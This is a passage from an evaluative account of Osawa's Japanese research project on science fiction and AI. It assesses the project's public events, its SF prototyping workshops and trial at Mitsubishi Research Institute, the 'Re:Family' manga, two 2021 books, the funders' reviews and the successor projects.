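Without the survey, the project's evidence about the public is mostly audience figures. Osawa nevertheless states in the final report that *S-F Magazine* and various events had spread the results of the expert-discussion strand through society.

Osawa lists 18 events that the project organised or supported. Their attendance adds up to 1,626, though most figures are round numbers and some people surely came more than once. Ten of the events drew 40 people or fewer. Several took place at academic conferences or SF conventions, where the audience was already interested in the subject.

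The largest event was a talk in September 2019 at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, where 320 people heard Osawa and Miyake discuss AI and the future with David Cage, the writer and director of the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. The second largest was the symposium at which Rekimoto spoke, a free online event on science, technology and imagination during the pandemic, which drew 226 people over two days in March 2021. Other speakers discussed plague and the end of the world in Russian and East European literature, and the use of SF as teaching material in Chinese schools. The talk on Chinese SF prompted many questions from viewers.

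These numbers measure interest rather than influence. Someone who attends an evening talk by a game director about androids probably already had opinions about AI, and may have left with the same ones. Osawa reports no questionnaire about attitudes before and after either event. The team collected audience comments at the JSAI conference and the Japanese SF convention in the summer of 2019, but used them to improve the scoring of fictional AIs. It also used software from another research project to analyse a discussion at a Tokyo bookshop in March 2019, but this brought out the concerns of the critics and novelists on stage, not those of the 40 people listening.

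The team could easily have learned more at Miraikan by asking both the audience and other museum visitors the same few questions about AI before the talk, immediately afterwards and a month later. The two groups would still have differed, because the audience had chosen to attend, but a change that appeared only in the audience and lasted a month would have been useful evidence.

The project's online interviews about SF drew more than 3,000 views, and a series of conversations about SF prototyping drew more than 1,800. View counts are even weaker evidence, since they can include people who left after a few seconds. Television probably reached far more people than all of this combined. Osawa appeared on a Nippon TV programme in January 2020 and on NHK's educational channel that March, but he gives no audience figures for either.

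## Stories and workshops made with science fiction writers

Hase was supposed to commission stories in the project's last two years, because Osawa wanted them to build on the survey results. Those results came late, since the journal accepted the classification of fictional AIs only in the last fiscal year. By then the team had turned to SF prototyping, which it began with Arizona State University and Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI), a Japanese think tank, near the end of the 2019 fiscal year, which closed in March 2020. Osawa doesn't say that the delays caused this change, but the dates make it likely that they contributed. The final report lists no collection of stories commissioned from the survey results.

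The team was also preparing a project on AI and mystery fiction with JSAI and Hayakawa, the publisher of *S-F Magazine*. Osawa wrote in the third annual report that it had been suspended because of the pandemic, and in the final report that it had been cancelled, partly for the same reason. A smaller project went ahead, in which researchers themselves wrote SF with the manga artist Kyuri Yamada for a special issue of the Information Processing Society of Japan's journal.

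The change affected who created the stories as well as the schedule. In the original plan, a novelist would write and the public would respond. In SF prototyping, the participants make up the story themselves, and their discussion matters at least as much as the text. They start from their own interests, so the workshop has no obvious place for the survey's findings about earlier fiction.

### How a workshop runs

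Osawa gives the fullest account of the method in the report of a short follow-up study, *責任ある研究とイノベーションを促進する SF プロトタイピング手法の企画調査* ("Planning Study for SF Prototyping Methods that Promote Responsible Research and Innovation").

A facilitator first divides the participants into small groups. At Hibiya High School in Tokyo, 30 students worked in five groups of six in December 2021. Each person names things that have been on their mind lately or that they are particular about. The group then combines these into "future words", names for things that don't exist yet. One example, from a test of the team's software, is an "eat and get thin" social robot. Participants then have to decide what such an absurd-sounding robot does and who would want one.

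The group treats its invention as a gadget in a story, gives it to characters and works out what happens to them. Finally, the participants reason backwards from the imagined society to what people should do now, a method planners call backcasting. When a professional author takes part, the result can be a finished short story. In a later variation, participants act out their plot as a skit.

The team combined its own workshop method with one proposed by Ruth Wylie, assistant director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, but Osawa does not report which steps came from which. The future words are probably Miyamoto's, since Osawa based the planning study's workshops on methods Miyamoto had developed. According to Osawa, a company using the original American method assembles a team that includes writers to produce a picture of the future, while the Japanese version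 developed around the AI community and puts more emphasis on moving participants and readers emotionally in the process.

The software is more clearly a Japanese addition. Tomoya Minegishi, a research assistant at Tsukuba, led the development of a web application that shows each person's entries on everyone else's phone or computer and suggests combinations of words. It can run several groups at once and saves everything they enter. Researchers had previously extracted this material by hand. The team had also planned to measure how much each person spoke, so that no one would dominate, but Osawa does not list this among the finished functions.

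In an interview published by the electronics company Hitachi, Osawa says that people from different backgrounds often lack a common language and can't speak freely because of the balance of power between them. He argues for using stories partly because a story gives them something they can all discuss. This benefit is plausible in a company with a strict hierarchy, and researchers can test it by recording who speaks.

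### The trial at Mitsubishi Research Institute

The team ran its main test of the method online, during training for new employees at MRI. Some groups used SF prototyping and others used a conventional scenario method, and the researchers compared how each contributed to innovation. Osawa, Miyamoto and two co-authors, including Atsuya Fujimoto of MRI, presented the results as a poster at Interaction 2021, a Japanese conference.

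In its August 2022 evaluation of the whole project, the funder, RISTEX, reported that the two methods produced scenarios that were about equally acceptable in a business context. The SF groups' visions were judged more provocative, enjoyable and novel, but less realistic.

Participants in the SF groups also interacted more and produced a wider range of ideas than those in the scenario groups. RISTEX attributes this to the shared gadget, the focus on a character's story and the freedom SF gives people to make outlandish suggestions. In the scenario groups, discussion tended to build on the ideas of whichever individual had good ones.

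Neither RISTEX nor Osawa's reports to it give the number of participants, the rating scales, the scores, or any details of who rated the visions and how the employees were assigned to groups. Readers therefore can't tell how large the differences were or whether a few talkative people produced them. The participants had also all just joined the same think tank, so they may have been unusually comfortable writing about the future.

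The results are believable, partly because they aren't all flattering. People told to write science fiction would be expected to produce stranger and less realistic ideas. The difference in how the groups talked is more interesting, because it supports Osawa's argument that a story helps more people contribute. But the equal business acceptability weakens any claim that the method is a better route to new products.

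Later studies looked more closely at the discussions. In *ANALYSIS OF PARTICIPANTS’ DISCOURSES IN A WORKSHOP USING CREATIVE WRITING*, Minegishi, Osawa and colleagues (2023) analysed what people said in a workshop, which they noted little earlier research had done. In *寸劇を用いたSFプロトタイピングの参加者評価* ("Evaluating Participants in SF Prototyping Using Skits"), Fujiki, Minegishi and Osawa (2024) found that participants who talked more in the discussion moved less when acting out the plot. If talking and moving are both meant to indicate involvement, the two measures conflict. The researchers say there are still few measures of the method's results or of how absorbed participants become.

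### "Her Tastes" and the other fiction

The project's best-documented piece of fiction is the manga "Her Tastes". Miyamoto wrote the story and Hitomi Takenouchi drew it. Takahiro Morio and Hideyuki Ando advised on the setting, and Shinya Yashiro edited it. At a manga hackathon, it won the grand prize and an award named after the manga artist Yasuo Ohtagaki. The awards were not entirely independent, because the festival was co-organised by HITE-Media, the media project of the programme that funded Osawa's team.

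"Her Tastes" became the first episode of a series, "Re:Family", which HITE-Media published.

| Episode | Date | Japanese subtitle, translated |
|---|---|---|
| "Her Tastes" | June 2020 | "Taste Teaches Love" |
| "A Mother" | July 2021 | "In Space, a Mother Raises" |
| "Another Choice" | October 2021 | "Deciding Makes You" |
| "Every Homecoming" | December 2021 | "To Each Their Own 'Welcome Home'" |

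Osawa lists the makers and awards but doesn't summarise the plots. Judging by the titles, the series is about how family ties change when technology changes how people live, and "Her Tastes" is about what a flavour can teach someone about love. That would be a good subject for this kind of fiction, because readers can have an opinion about it without understanding the technology.

Osawa classifies "Re:Family" as SF prototyping, but "Her Tastes" had already attracted attention by November 2019, before the work with Arizona and MRI began. It is therefore better evidence of what a writer, an artist and advisers can make together than of what the later workshop method adds. In June 2021 the makers published an imaginary round-table discussion about how "beginners at the future" could write SF together, which suggests they thought the collaboration itself worth explaining.

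The manga also came close to the original plan for image design. The National Taiwan Museum of Fine Arts exhibited "Her Tastes" in late 2021, and the team handed out an English version of "Re:Family" at that year's World Science Fiction Convention, where Osawa says it was well received. The plan had been to collect and analyse readers' reactions, but he reports no such analysis.

For a broader view of the fiction, Osawa's planning study examined 16 SF prototyping works published in Japan in 2021. They use AI in four ways:

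- as part of society's infrastructure
- to record and support people's physical activity
- as an agent that solves problems through conversation
- as an agent that helps people deal with one another.

Some of the plots assume that society will be reformed, while others take the present system for granted. Osawa found the greatest novelty in stories where technology reconnects divided communities.

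Osawa also reports as a finding that all 16 works contain AI, but the abstract of the resulting paper describes them as 16 works about AI, so the team may have selected them for that reason. The four uses are more informative. They resemble the infrastructure and buddy types that the classification paper recommended, and none is defined by a conflict between people and machines. The writers may have moved beyond the stereotypes, or companies may just prefer stories in which their products help.

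Osawa acknowledges that writing a prototype involves more constraints than writing ordinary fiction. To study them, the team used crowdsourcing to compare five stories from MRI's SF prototyping with five that the same authors wrote freely about a similar period. The comparison was well chosen because it held the author constant, but the planning study reports no results from it.

### The two books of 2021

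*SFプロトタイピング* ("SF Prototyping"), which Hayakawa published in 2021, brought the method to a wider audience. Miyamoto and Osawa edited it with Yuki Namba, a philosopher of art. It combines essays with discussions from an online series called the "SF Prototyping Futurology Congress", with episodes on narrative, art, business and innovation. The team also planned to include its analysis of the MRI trial.

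The subtitle describes a "new strategy" for getting innovation from SF. Diamond, a business publisher, released the second book, *SF思考* ("SF Thinking"), by Fujimoto, Miyamoto and Sekine, who was the fourth author of the poster on the MRI trial. It covers skills for thinking about business and one's own future. Both books were clearly meant for people at work, rather than the general readers the original plan was aimed at.

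### Did the project start a movement?

In the final report, Osawa writes that the scenario strand created an SF prototyping "movement", which he considers the project's largest contribution to society. He gives no count of companies using the method before and after the project. He also says in the third annual report that confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing some of its work with companies and research institutes, so some of the evidence is unavailable.

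RISTEX largely agreed with him. Its evaluators, who could compare several projects, called SF prototyping the project's greatest result. They thought the project had become one of the starting points of a boom in Japan, which is a more modest claim than saying it created the movement.

Some of the 13 evaluators had connections to the project, though. One worked at MRI, another, Hitoshi Matsubara, was among the researchers interviewed for *S-F Magazine*, and a third, Yuko Murakami, had spoken at the project's 2021 symposium. The panel reviewed five other projects in the same round, and its report mentions no recusals. These connections call for some caution about the praise, although the panel also criticized the project.

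In a September 2021 report promoting SF prototyping, Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, a different firm from MRI, linked the boom to the pandemic, which had shown the world that events from SF stories could happen. The method also already existed in the United States. The project probably helped to meet a demand that was growing anyway, as it had a workshop method, a think tank and two books ready in 2021.

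The method has spread since then. In early 2024, Miyamoto led a two-day workshop at which, according to the University of Tokyo's virtual reality centre, 14 employees of six companies and seven students imagined job hunting 40 years ahead. In one of their futures, students taste companies as a sommelier tastes wine. Itoh, Sasaki and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal of Science Fiction Prototyping Framework for Creation of New Business*, designed their own six-phase version, which they presented in a conference session that Osawa co-organised. Ishikawa, Nanbu and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen Participatory Workshop on the Future Ssociety with Science and Technology*, used the method with members of the public, which is a better sign of independent uptake.

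It is less clear whether this was the kind of success the project was intended to achieve. The project began with the accusation that engineers used SF for their own purposes. In the final report, Osawa names entrepreneurs and company employees as the beneficiaries of the scenario strand, and developers, researchers, experts, students and educators as the beneficiaries of the other strands. He does not list the general public, whose imagination the design half of the project was supposed to improve.

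Osawa distinguishes SF prototyping from corporate publicity because a story about a bad future can also change how participants think. Writers take part from the start, so a company can't simply take a machine from a finished novel and ignore the plot. This answers the complaint about context, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about self-interest, since a company that pays for a workshop can choose the subject and keep the story secret.

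RISTEX judged overall that the project had achieved "a certain level of results". The programme gave a project on foresight methods the higher grade of "sufficient" results in 2020, and judged the results of a project on the philosophy of AI "limited" in 2022. The evaluators praised the energy of Osawa's team but wanted a deeper account of whose imagination had been updated, and how. They complained that the final report listed activities but included very little about what came of them. They also asked for a searchable public database of the SF works, and noted that the project had not tried to observe creativity in young people.

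Osawa submitted the final report in February 2022, before the panel wrote this, so the report contains no reply. He had already conceded part of the point in the planning study, where he writes that academic evidence for the effects of SF prototyping is thin and that practitioners rely on the experience of writers and consultants. He also warns that an entertaining story can push a discussion in one direction.

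### The successor projects

The planning study ran from October 2021 to March 2022 under a different RISTEX programme, on the ethical, legal and social issues of new technology. The team set out to analyse how facilitators help participants create ideas together, to build software to support them, and to find areas where the method would be useful. Besides the high-school workshop, the team held one in the city of Hokuto, Yamanashi Prefecture, to test the method's use in local government.

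In May 2022, RISTEX concluded that the study had mostly met its goals, but found the method's contribution to ethical and social questions unclear and thought the groundwork for a full research project was still at an early stage. It asked for an analysis of the method's problems. *Classification of Challenges and Potential of AI Application in Co-Creation and Evaluation* (Miyamoto, Ogawa and colleagues, 2024) still described the methodology as unsettled, even as more organisations were using it to develop businesses and corporate visions.

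Osawa has continued this work at Keio University, which now has a centre for science fiction research. In a 2025 study, he worked with SF writers on the future of cybernetic avatars, for a project in the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme. He argues that researchers usually start with the technology they have and look for uses for it. He suggests that backcasting, or reasoning backwards from a shared story about the future, may work better when projects in several fields have to fit together. Here the method helps researchers coordinate rather than letting the public judge a technology.

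His largest current project, "Imagination Studies for Posthuman Society", returns to imagination in general and examines what human imagination should be like in a society shared with machines. It runs from July 2024 to March 2030 with 88.66 million yen from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS). Six groups cover literature, cognitive psychology, informatics, management, art and public dialogue about science. Divided equally, the funding is about 2.6 million yen per group per year, which is not much for such a broad programme. The plans include SF prototyping, creative work by people and AI together, and lessons to develop children's imagination, which the researchers will try out in classrooms. The lessons would partly fill the gap that RISTEX had noticed about young people.

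In its review for fiscal 2025, JSPS said that the six groups mean very different things by "imagination", and that combining their results into serious scholarship would take considerable effort. It told Osawa to show more explicit leadership. It also found it hard to see how the project's many events had helped to build the new field or an international network. RISTEX had made a similar comment about activities and results three years earlier.
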